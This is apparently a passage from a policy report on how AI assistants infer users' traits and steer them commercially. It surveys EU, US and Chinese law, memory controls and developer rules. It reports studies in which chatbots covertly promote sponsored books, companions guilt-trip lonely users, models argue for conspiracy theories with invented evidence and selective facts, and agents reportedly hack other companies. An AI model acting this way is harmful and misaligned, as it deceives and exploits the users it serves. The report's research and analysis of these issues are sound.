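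The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law nationwide, has no general privacy statute, so it relies on a ban on unfair or deceptive practices. This makes a company's promises very important. In 2023, the FTC required the online therapy service BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for sharing customers' email addresses with advertisers after promising to keep health data private. The addresses revealed something about customers' health because they showed that the customers had sought therapy. If OpenAI used inferred illnesses to choose ads despite a promise not to, the FTC could argue deception in the same way. But the company could reply that its promise does not cover a conversation about meetings.

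In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they use and share personal information from conversations. In October 2026, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection investigation, and CBS News reported that the documents it sought included privacy policies. A subpoena demands evidence and does not mean that either company broke the law.

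### Consent to inferences nobody can list

All rules that rely on consent face the objection that people cannot give informed consent to inferences nobody can list in advance. *Beyond PII* found that users are poor at predicting what a model can infer. The company cannot list the inferences either, because they depend on what the user will write later.

Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum pointed out in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014) that a system can learn from the few people who reveal a trait how to recognise it in everyone else. If enough users who complain about mornings also mention an illness, the model can guess that another user who complains about mornings has it, even though she never agreed to disclose it. Her refusal would protect her only if it also stopped the company from using what it had learned from others to make guesses about her.

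However, people sometimes consent to an inquiry without knowing what it will reveal, as when a patient agrees to a blood test. This seems acceptable because the doctor will use the result for treatment, may not sell it, and has a duty to put the patient first. Each of these conditions has a counterpart in proposals for data law.

Limits on purpose require a company to list its uses of data, which is possible even though it can't list its inferences. The GDPR already prohibits companies from using data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which they collected it. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Court ruled that a social network may not use all the data it holds for targeted advertising without limits on time or type. Under a strict reading, a company could use the details the woman gave for her sick note to write the note and for little else. But companies choose how to describe their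 purposes, and "to personalise your experience" could cover almost anything.

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed that companies should have to justify high-risk inferences before drawing them. Companies would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why they need the inference and how reliable their method is. This would catch many unreliable guesses, such as those about how often someone feels depressed. It would offer less protection against an accurate guess that a company uses to exploit someone, unless regulators seriously examine whether the company needs the inference.

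Bans on certain uses of data do not depend on what users can foresee. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from targeting ads through profiling based on special-category data. The EU designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so it is unclear whether this ban covers its ads. Maryland's privacy law prohibits the sale of sensitive data even with consent, and allows companies to process such data only where strictly necessary for a product the person requested. But a seller can target people interested in morning routines and energy instead of using the word "fatigue". If a ban covers every such substitute, it starts to cover ordinary advertising too. C-184/20 created the same difficulty for Article 9 of the GDPR.

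A duty of loyalty would govern what the company does with an inference. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue that companies should not use people's data or design products in ways that conflict with the interests of those who trust them. An assistant that remembered the woman's fatigue could suggest a blood test under this duty, but promoting a sponsor's tablets would breach it, whatever settings she had accepted. The duty suits assistants better than most websites because people ask assistants for advice.

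Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the main objection to Jack Balkin's proposal that online companies should owe fiduciary duties to their users in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of a company that depends on targeted advertising already owe duties to its shareholders, and a vague duty to users might change little while making stricter regulation seem unnecessary. The objection is weaker against a duty that names specific conflicts, such as taking payment to slant advice. Neither the GDPR nor US federal law imposes a general duty of this kind on AI companies. If either did, a court would still have to establish that an assistant favoured a product because of the payment.

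## Laws against manipulation and undisclosed advertising

Data protection law limits what a company may infer about a user, and other laws limit how the company may then influence that user. The EU's AI Act bans manipulation by AI only if it is likely to cause significant harm, but consumer and advertising laws also cover hidden promotion that does little harm.

### The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation

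Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It prohibits anyone from marketing or using an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- **Technique:** The system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- **Objective or effect:** These techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
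- **Impaired decision:** They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause them to take one they would not otherwise have taken.
- **Significant harm:** The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The original proposal for the EU AI Act mentioned only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Act defines none of the three, so the main source on their meaning is the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. The guidelines do not bind the courts.

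The guidelines use "subliminal" broadly to include flashed images, faint sounds and misdirection, which means drawing attention to some content so that people miss other content. An answer that discusses vitamin tablets at length and never mentions a blood test might fit that description, even though every word is readable. Manipulative techniques aim to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, typically by exploiting biases or weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. A chatbot's ordinary factual errors generally don't count as deceptive if its provider has warned users and installed safeguards.

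The EU's ban on manipulative AI does not require intent. The European Commission expressly includes systems that learn to manipulate because training rewarded it, as Williams and colleagues' models did. But it exempts "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider took appropriate precautions, and it is hard to say when learned behavior is incidental.

To make an informed decision, people need to know their options, the risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. The guidelines borrow the test for an impaired decision from consumer law. An authority asks whether the technique would probably impair the judgement of an average member of the targeted group. It doesn't have to prove that the technique changed anyone's decision. If the system tailored its messages to one person, the authority can consider that person instead. The guidelines also note that in consumer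 law even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision.

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Its significance depends on how severe and lasting it is, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally are not significant enough.

Both the model's developer and the operator can break the law, each within its own role. A developer is expected to build in safeguards and prohibit manipulation in its terms of use, even if it never sees the operator's system prompt. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

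### The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because the law treats people in these groups as less able to protect themselves.

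The list of groups is closed. The European Commission includes people in extreme poverty and people in temporary situations such as unemployment or heavy debt. It excludes lonely people because anyone can be lonely, but adds that Article 5(1)(a) may cover their exploitation.

If the woman's fatigue were serious and lasting enough to count as a disability, Article 5(1)(b) could protect her. A box of tablets is cheap, so the harm would have to come from something other than the money she spent, for example if she relied on the tablets and put off seeing a doctor about a serious illness. The authority would then have to show that the company could reasonably have foreseen this.

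### Two cases in which harm decides

The e-book experiment is a good test of Article 5(1)(a). Suppose a commercial assistant promoted books as the persuasive chatbot did, without telling users that publishers had paid. In the second case, a companion app detects that a man is lonely, encourages him to depend on it, and then tells him it will be heartbroken unless he buys a yearly subscription.

| Condition | Sponsored e-book | Companion's subscription |
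| --- | --- | --- |
| Technique | Hidden promotion and one-sided warnings about other books | Guilt and emotional dependence |
| Objective or effect | An instruction to promote the book | Design choices that increase sales |
| Impaired decision | About one reader in three chose differently | Probable, if he would otherwise have refused |
| Significant harm | Unlikely, at an average price of $7.40 | Depends on the price, his income and his mental health |

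The bookseller would probably meet the first three conditions. The European Commission considers advertising legitimate in itself but expects lawful persuasion to disclose the system's objectives, which this promotion does not do. But the harm is at most the price of a book, and usually less, because the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others.

The number of buyers might change this. If the promotion changed the choices of a million people, their combined loss could reach $7.4 million. Denmark's regulator, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, explains in *Forbudt brug af AI* that harm must be serious either for the individual or because it affects many people. On that reading, a million small losses might be enough for the ban to apply. Under the Commission's guidelines, scale is also relevant, but the effect on each individual must be "material and significant", so the bookseller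 would almost certainly escape the ban.

The companion is a closer case. If the man pays €60 a year and can cancel, the financial harm is small and reversible. If he pays €2,400 a year from a low income and falls into debt, the harm could well be significant, and his poverty might also bring him under Article 5(1)(b). The same sales message could therefore be legal for one customer and illegal for another. Even a cheap subscription could be illegal if the app causes serious psychological harm. The guidelines give the example of a companion that makes users emotionally dependent and so risks suicidal behaviour. A companion that uses human-like emotion to make people enjoy it more is lawful, according to the guidelines, if it is unlikely to cause unhealthy attachment or other serious harm.

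### Emotions inferred from text

The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition generally do not cover an assistant that infers a user's mood from text. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or movements.

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering only systems that use biometric data, to be consistent with the definition of emotion recognition systems. It says, for example, that the ban doesn't cover analysing the emotional tone of a written article. Analysing the wording of a chat message would presumably not be covered either. A court could disagree, since the ban itself doesn't mention biometric data.

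The guidelines count keystroke patterns as biometric data, so an employer's chatbot is not allowed to infer an employee's mood from typing speed, though it apparently can from the words typed. An assistant that analyses a speaker's voice for signs of anger is also an emotion recognition system. A call centre is allowed to use one to monitor customers' emotions, but not employees'.

These rules do not cover the inference that the woman is tired, because it came from text and because the Act classes fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion. Data protection law still applies to the inference.

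Outside work and education, biometric emotion recognition is legal but regulated. Since August 2026, operators have had to tell people when they are exposed to it. Stricter duties for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition, will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

### European consumer and platform law

The bookseller is much more likely to break consumer law. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they otherwise wouldn't. It does not require significant harm. Hiding the commercial purpose of a message can be a misleading omission. The directive's blacklist also forbids search results that don't clearly disclose paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. A book recommendation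 based on a catalogue search resembles a search result, although the rule predates AI assistants.

The companion's guilt trip might be an aggressive practice, because the directive covers undue influence and the exploitation of a misfortune that impairs someone's judgement. For serious infringements across several EU countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in those countries.

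Authorities have begun to apply these rules to chatbots. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. It closed the case after DeepSeek promised better warnings. The case concerned what DeepSeek told users about its product, which is much easier to check than whether a hidden sponsor influences a chatbot's answers.

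The Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, using profiling to target ads at children, and basing ads on special-category data. These rules apply only to services that publish other people's content, such as social networks and marketplaces, so many assistants fall outside them. The ban on deceptive design also excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy its blue "verified" badge, which the Commission considered deceptive design.

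The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* cites Article 9 of the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which bans subliminal techniques in commercial communications. Unlike the AI Act, this rule doesn't require harm. It would cover a brand name flashed during a generated advertisement on a streaming service, but not a chatbot's written answer.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

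The Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every EU country. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that this would let the Commission investigate widespread infringements itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit any business from running an online interface that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". This would extend the rule for platforms to every company that sells to consumers online, including those that provide AI assistants. If "interface" means only menus, buttons and layout, and not the wording of an answer, a company could still have its assistant quietly disparage a sponsor's rivals. The Commission could add practices to a blacklist of deceptive designs without a new law.

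The proposal would also extend the ban on ads targeted with special-category data beyond platforms. The extended ban would probably cover an assistant that used an inferred illness to choose an ad. But EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's impact assessment favoured a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, and that the article on targeted advertising doesn't include it. That article could therefore offer the lonely man no protection if the app relied only on his loneliness.

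Another change that might help him would widen the general test for vulnerable consumers to include people in any "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Severe loneliness or a recent bereavement might qualify, though Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act covers neither.

In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question its scope and coherence. They leave open whether it would adequately protect consumers when AI agents are involved. Parliament and the national governments have not yet taken positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the law enters into force.

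### Manipulation in the code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can comply. It lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

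This puts manipulation in the same category as some of the gravest risks from AI, but the code defines it narrowly, as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition would cover a model that could secretly sway an election, but not a sponsored book recommendation, unless the recommendation revealed a capability that someone could use on that scale.

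Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The European Parliamentary Research Service stresses that following the code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

### Enforcement and criticism of the AI Act

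National authorities enforce the bans in Article 5, and anyone who believes a company has broken them can complain. Denmark's regulator, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, including in the telemarketing industry. No authority appears to have announced a fine for manipulation under Article 5. The Commission's first reported investigation under the Act concerns hacking rather than manipulation. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the Commission's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other companies, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such conduct.

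Some critics find the ban on manipulation too vague. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Juan Pablo Bermúdez and colleagues, 2023) discusses the objection that a strict reading of "subliminal" would miss most manipulation by AI, and proposes a broader definition that still excludes ordinary influence. Additions to the final text solved much of that problem, but one of them, "purposefully manipulative", is no clearer than "subliminal". The guidelines repeatedly call for case-by-case assessment, so a company that risks a fine of 7% of its turnover can't be sure in advance which sales techniques are legal.

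Others consider the ban too narrow. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that manipulation can do harm gradually, without any single event serious enough to meet the threshold. The guidelines partly address this by taking cumulative effects into account. But under the same guidelines, authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

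A high threshold is reasonable if other laws cover lesser harms, and for hidden advertising they mostly do. Political persuasion is less well covered. An operator that secretly told its assistant to argue against universal basic income wouldn't be selling anything, so consumer law wouldn't apply. The small shift in opinion that Velez and colleagues measured is unlikely to count as significant harm. Since October 2025, an EU regulation has required labels on political ads and explicit consent to the use of personal data for targeting them online. It is unclear whether an assistant's remarks would count as political advertising if no party or campaign had paid for them.

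### Deception and native advertising in the United States

The United States has no federal ban comparable to Article 5, so the FTC again has to rely on its power over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent or significant harm.

The FTC's 2015 policy on native advertising (ads that look like independent content) fits the sponsored e-book well. Under the policy, an ad can be deceptive because it hides that it is an ad, even if its claims about the product are all true. In a 2023 blog post, FTC staff applied this idea to generative AI and advised that people should know if an AI product's answer steers them towards something because of a commercial relationship.

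The FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, require clear disclosure when someone who recommends a product has been paid. The revision extended the Guides to endorsers that only appear to be people, such as computer-generated influencers. An assistant that openly presents itself as software may not be an endorser under the Guides, so the FTC's native advertising policy is the safer basis for a case.

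In 2016, the clothing retailer Lord & Taylor settled FTC charges that it had paid 50 fashion influencers to post pictures of a dress, and had placed a favourable magazine article, without disclosing the payments. It had to stop such practices but paid no fine. For a first offence of this kind, the FTC usually can't impose a civil penalty unless the company also broke a specific rule.

A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. The FTC has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial. This position is closer to the Danish reading of the AI Act than to the European Commission's.

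The lonely man's subscription might also come under a federal law on online subscriptions, which requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to cancel. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult. But this law would not prohibit the companion from making the man feel guilty before he cancelled, if it stated its price clearly and let him cancel with one click.

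### State chatbot laws

Several states have passed more specific rules.

| State | Main rule | In force | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Companion chatbots must reveal that they are AI if users could be misled, have a procedure for suicidal users, and remind children to take breaks | January 2026 | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York | AI companions must regularly remind users that they are not human and have a procedure for suicidal users | November 2025 | Up to $15,000 a day |
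| Texas | Nobody may develop or deploy AI with the intention of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime | January 2026 | Up to $200,000 per violation |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots must label ads and may not use what users write to choose or tailor them | May 2025 | Up to $2,500 per violation |

Utah's law comes closest to banning what the woman's assistant did, because it covers both the undisclosed sponsor and the use of her words to choose the product, but it applies only to chatbots that offer something like therapy. The other three laws concentrate on suicide, violence and the false impression that a chatbot is human. Users who are reminded every hour that an assistant is an AI may still not know who is paying for its advice.

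An older California law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It has the same limitation, since most users already know that ChatGPT is not a person.

State authorities can also use ordinary consumer law. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general began investigating Meta and the companion service Character.AI for possibly misleading people by marketing chatbots as mental health support.

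### China's rules on human-like AI services

China regulates emotional manipulation more directly. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft prohibited providers from harming users' mental health through emotional manipulation, and from using misleading information or "emotional traps" to lead them into unreasonable decisions. Providers could not make dependence a design goal, and they had to let users leave easily, which would rule out many of the replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. Five Chinese authorities issued the final measures in April 2026, which took effect on 15 July.

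Under the draft's wording, the lonely man would not have to show that the subscription had caused him significant harm. But the term "unreasonable decisions" is at least as vague as anything in the AI Act and gives officials wide discretion. The draft referred mainly to existing laws for penalties and allowed authorities to suspend a service that refused to correct violations. The sponsored e-book would more naturally fall under China's internet advertising rules, which have required clear labels on ads since 2023.

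The draft also required providers to recognise signs of extreme emotion and dependence, and to intervene. A provider can do this only by continually assessing its users' feelings. The resulting profile would help the provider protect a lonely user, but it would also show when that user is easiest to persuade.

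## Safeguards in products and models

The woman with the sick note can hardly use her legal rights if she does not know that the assistant guessed she was tired or that a sponsor paid. Safeguards in the product could protect her without her having to complain. They can act on her message before it reaches the model, on the stored profile, on the assistant's objective or on the answer.

### Rewriting messages and keeping less

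A rewriting tool removes clues about the writer from a message before the assistant receives it. The woman's employer needs to know that she was ill for two days, but the note doesn't need her remark about mornings, so a tool could delete it. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) relies on this difference between clues that a request needs and clues that it doesn't. It measures what a rewrite still gives away by having a model guess the writer's attributes from the original and the rewritten text, using the same prompts.

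Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts what ChatGPT would store about a user, warns of sensitive entries and suggests a different wording. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They report that over 94% of the rewritten messages no longer tied the sensitive fact to the user. However, a model can still infer that someone who asks how to quit cannabis probably smokes it. Half of ChatGPT's rewrites failed the stricter test in Wang and colleagues' *Beyond PII*, even though ChatGPT was told which attribute to hide. In practice, a tool would have to protect every attribute at once. Rewriting can also make the answers less helpful, as it did in Kaneko and colleagues' simulation.

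The tool's protection also depends on where it runs. If ChatGPT does the rewriting, OpenAI still receives the original message. Attribution Shield uses freely downloadable models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, which are too large for most phones. A small model on the user's device could answer simple requests without sending anything to a company, though its answers would usually be weaker. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) suggests a compromise in which the most sensitive memories stay on the device and the assistant receives only a disguised version.

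Short retention stops an assistant from combining clues across conversations, though it can still make inferences within one. If the assistant had discarded the sick-note conversation, ten days later it would have had no information about her mornings. Users can get part of this protection from temporary chats, which add nothing to memory, but only the company can decide how long its servers keep the text. The drawback is that people have to explain themselves again to an assistant without memory.

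### Displays of the user's profile

A display can show users what a model has inferred about them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a prototype built for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The researchers trained probes on 13,900 invented conversations to read four attributes from the model's activations: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. TalkTuner adds an unfinished sentence after the user's message, such as "I think the age of this user is", and a probe reads the activations at the end of that sentence. A panel beside the chat shows the model's current guesses with a confidence level for each.

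Users can also overrule a guess. TalkTuner then shifts the activations:

h′ = h + N v

The researchers shifted the model's activations by a set amount along the direction associated with a chosen setting, such as high socioeconomic status. They tried opposite settings on 30 questions per attribute, and GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to their settings in 93% to 100% of cases. The model originally suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after a shift to low socioeconomic status it wrote that there were no direct flights.

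Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, used TalkTuner to get advice on clothes, travel and exercise. After six turns, the model's guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Over whole conversations, its guesses were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%). Nearly half the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One who had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day plan after he lowered the setting for his socioeconomic status. Five described the display as uncomfortable, but participants overall strongly wanted to see the model's guesses about them. One said that if the guesses were always there, she would rather see and adjust them.

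TalkTuner shows people a hidden inference and lets them test its effect, which a list of stored memories cannot do. But it covers only four attributes that the researchers chose in advance, and fatigue is not one of them. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a more flexible display called Latent Mirror. The display might show that the model has inferred a chronic health condition, quote the remarks behind the inference, and let the user suppress the inference and compare the answers. This would suit the woman's case well, but Latent Mirror is still a proposal.

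Only a company with access to the model's activations can offer such a display, and it may have reasons to make the display flattering. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) warns that a provider could lower the displayed level of sycophancy to make its chatbot look more reliable. Users might not notice the change. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), a display of a chatbot's likely traits raised people's trust without changing how they designed the chatbot.

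### Memory controls in current products

Several assistants already let users read and delete stored memories. In early 2026, OpenAI told users on its help pages, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". But Zaman and Hoque point out that ChatGPT made nearly all the memory updates they studied without a request from the user. OpenAI also says that it trains ChatGPT not to store sensitive information unless the user asks. In Dash and colleagues' data, 7% of memory entries contained special-category data, and 54% of participants had at least one such entry. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o labeled the entries and agreed with human reviewers only 74% of the time.

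Jarin and colleagues tested whether memory controls work. In June and July 2026, they created accounts for two invented people on five products and mentioned up to 83 personal attributes in ordinary conversations, without asking the assistants to remember anything. They compared each product's memory page with what its assistant revealed when questioned, then deleted everything and asked again.

| Product | Attributes stored | Visible on the memory page | Direct questions that still revealed an attribute after deletion |
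| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 27% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 13% |
| Copilot | 40% | 0% | 24% |
| Gemini | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 0.6% |

About half of what ChatGPT stored did not appear on its memory page, so a user who deleted every visible entry would have missed the rest. Lucky guesses may explain some of the answers after deletion, especially Claude's 0.6%, but not plausibly ChatGPT's continued mentions of ulcerative colitis and an approved work visa. The researchers tested the products from outside, so they could not establish where the remaining information came from.

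When pasted text contained phrases such as "remember this", Copilot stored 65% of the attributes instead of 40%, and Claude stored 47% instead of 31%. If the woman pasted in a long email from her manager containing such a phrase, she could save facts about her health without intending to. In another test, Gemini wrote emails to an outside recipient, and 71% of the attributes appeared in at least one email, although they had not been supplied in those conversations.

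Companies could fix some of this by deciding in advance what an assistant should never store. *What should AI forget?* (2026) proposes keeping certain kinds of information out of memory by default, which would protect people who never open the memory page. But the assistant may then forget an allergy that the user wanted it to remember. A filter for health data might also let through "prefers afternoon meetings", which gives much the same clue as the remark about mornings.

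Deletion is harder when the system has derived one entry from another. The woman might delete the record of her sick note but leave behind the conclusion that she is probably ill. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) tests DeLLM, a memory system with a provenance graph, which records where stored information came from. Deleting a message can then also remove what the system derived from it. The paper treats a model that saves no conversations as the best case for deletion.

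### Keeping the sponsor out of the recommendation

A perfectly accurate memory page would not tell the woman that somebody had paid to promote the tablets. The most direct safeguard against that is to keep all information about sponsors away from the model that writes the recommendation. If X is everything the user has asked and told the assistant, S is the identity of the sponsor and A is the answer, the aim is:

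P(A | X, S) = P(A | X)

The condition is demanding because it requires that replacing one sponsor with another, or with none, leave the probability of every answer unchanged. Removing the sponsor from the system prompt is not enough if the product search lists sponsored goods first, or if the company trains the model on which answers led to purchases. But removing it can eliminate most of the effect, since the instruction to persuade changed far more choices in the e-book experiment than listing the sponsored book first did.

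OpenAI promises this kind of separation for ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the company intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time in the app that doesn't benefit the user. It also commits OpenAI never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. These promises cover OpenAI's own products, but businesses that build assistants on its models have not made the same commitments.

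Anthropic keeps ads out of Claude. *Claude is a space to think* argues that the most useful conversation may be short, but that a company paid for attention has reason to prolong it. It accepts that some advertising is more transparent than others, but expects advertising to expand once a company depends on the revenue. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business customers instead, so those customers pay for the safeguard. The company also benefits commercially from the contrast with its main rival, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

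Publishing system prompts is much cheaper, and the risk of discovery might deter an operator from instructing a model to favour a sponsor. Readers would still have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, and they would learn nothing from it about the model's training. Outside auditors can check for the effects of both the prompt in use and the training by comparing answers with and without the sponsor, if the company gives them enough access.

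### Developers' rules against manipulation

Model developers can also restrict what operators make their models do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, prohibits using them for targeted or large-scale manipulation. It gives OpenAI's fixed rules the most authority, followed by the company's system-level rules, the operator's instructions, the user's instructions and finally guidelines that anyone can override. The latest update, dated 18 August in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), mainly concerns teenagers, false premises and models' honesty about their own limits.

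This ranking leaves room for milder forms of covert persuasion. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that an explicit instruction can override, and OpenAI argues that requiring an explicit instruction keeps any change transparent. The change is transparent to a user who gives the instruction, but users normally can't see instructions that an operator puts in a system prompt, and the operator outranks them. An operator's instruction to describe one brand of vitamins more favourably might therefore be treated as ordinary customisation unless OpenAI's other rules or usage policies prevent it.

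Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company rewrote in January 2026, instructs the model not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their reason, even if an operator asks it to. It also includes a test for covert persuasion, which is that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. The sponsored answer about the tablets would fail that test.

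Models do not always follow their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 2,360 prompts and language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old. OpenAI says its newer models comply better, but that none of its models yet fully reflects the *Model Spec*, partly because training can accidentally teach unwanted behaviour and cannot cover every situation.

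El-Sayed and colleagues recommend testing for manipulation as well as writing rules against it. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets a threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. Two months later, the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this threshold. Such tests are of little use for assessing everyday commercial steering, because a model could stay far below the threshold and still persuade many users to buy products such as vitamin tablets.

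### An instruction to be accurate

Another answer-level safeguard is to tell the model to be truthful. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans across a series of experiments. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model secretly instructed to argue for or against it. The table shows how far three versions of GPT-4o moved participants' belief on a 100-point scale.

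| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |

OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. The instruction to be accurate cut the model's power to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds, and left its power to debunk them largely intact. It worked in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory at all, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, it did argue for the theory but had only 64% of its usual effect, or about 7.6 points. Together:

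0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3

This is close to the measured 4.6. By this calculation, about half of the reduction comes from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory, and the rest comes from weaker arguments.

In a further experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | False claims | Change in belief |
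| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14 |

GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly resists such instructions, but a published rule against manipulation does not guarantee resistance, as Claude's result shows. GPT-5.2's resistance also does not seem to extend to commerce, since it promoted sponsored books in the e-book experiment about as effectively as the other models did.

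Corrections also worked, and participants believed the theory less after a second conversation rebutted the false claims than they had at the start. But correcting someone requires knowing that they were misled, and participants gave no sign of knowing. They rated the model that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and more collaborative than the one that debunked them.

### Why accuracy is not enough

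Even with the instruction, the most accurate quarter of conversations raised belief in the theories by about 5 points. The model chose suggestive facts and left out their context, a tactic Costello and colleagues call paltering. Fact-checking each sentence separately would therefore find few errors.

The same instruction would probably do less against a sponsored recommendation. Fact-checking classified 91% of the conspiracy theories as false, so a model limited to the truth soon ran short of good arguments for them. There are plenty of true things to say in favour of vitamin tablets. Suppose the woman starts with even odds that the tablets are worth buying. Two true facts, that they contain B12 and that a lack of B12 causes tiredness, each double the odds. Two others, that extra B12 seldom helps people who get enough and that most people do, each divide the odds by three. With all four facts,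 the odds are:

1 × 2 × 2 × ⅓ × ⅓ = 4/9

That is a probability of about 31%. If the assistant mentions only the first two and she doesn't suspect that anything is missing, the odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A safeguard would have to govern which facts the assistant includes, which is much harder to specify than accuracy.

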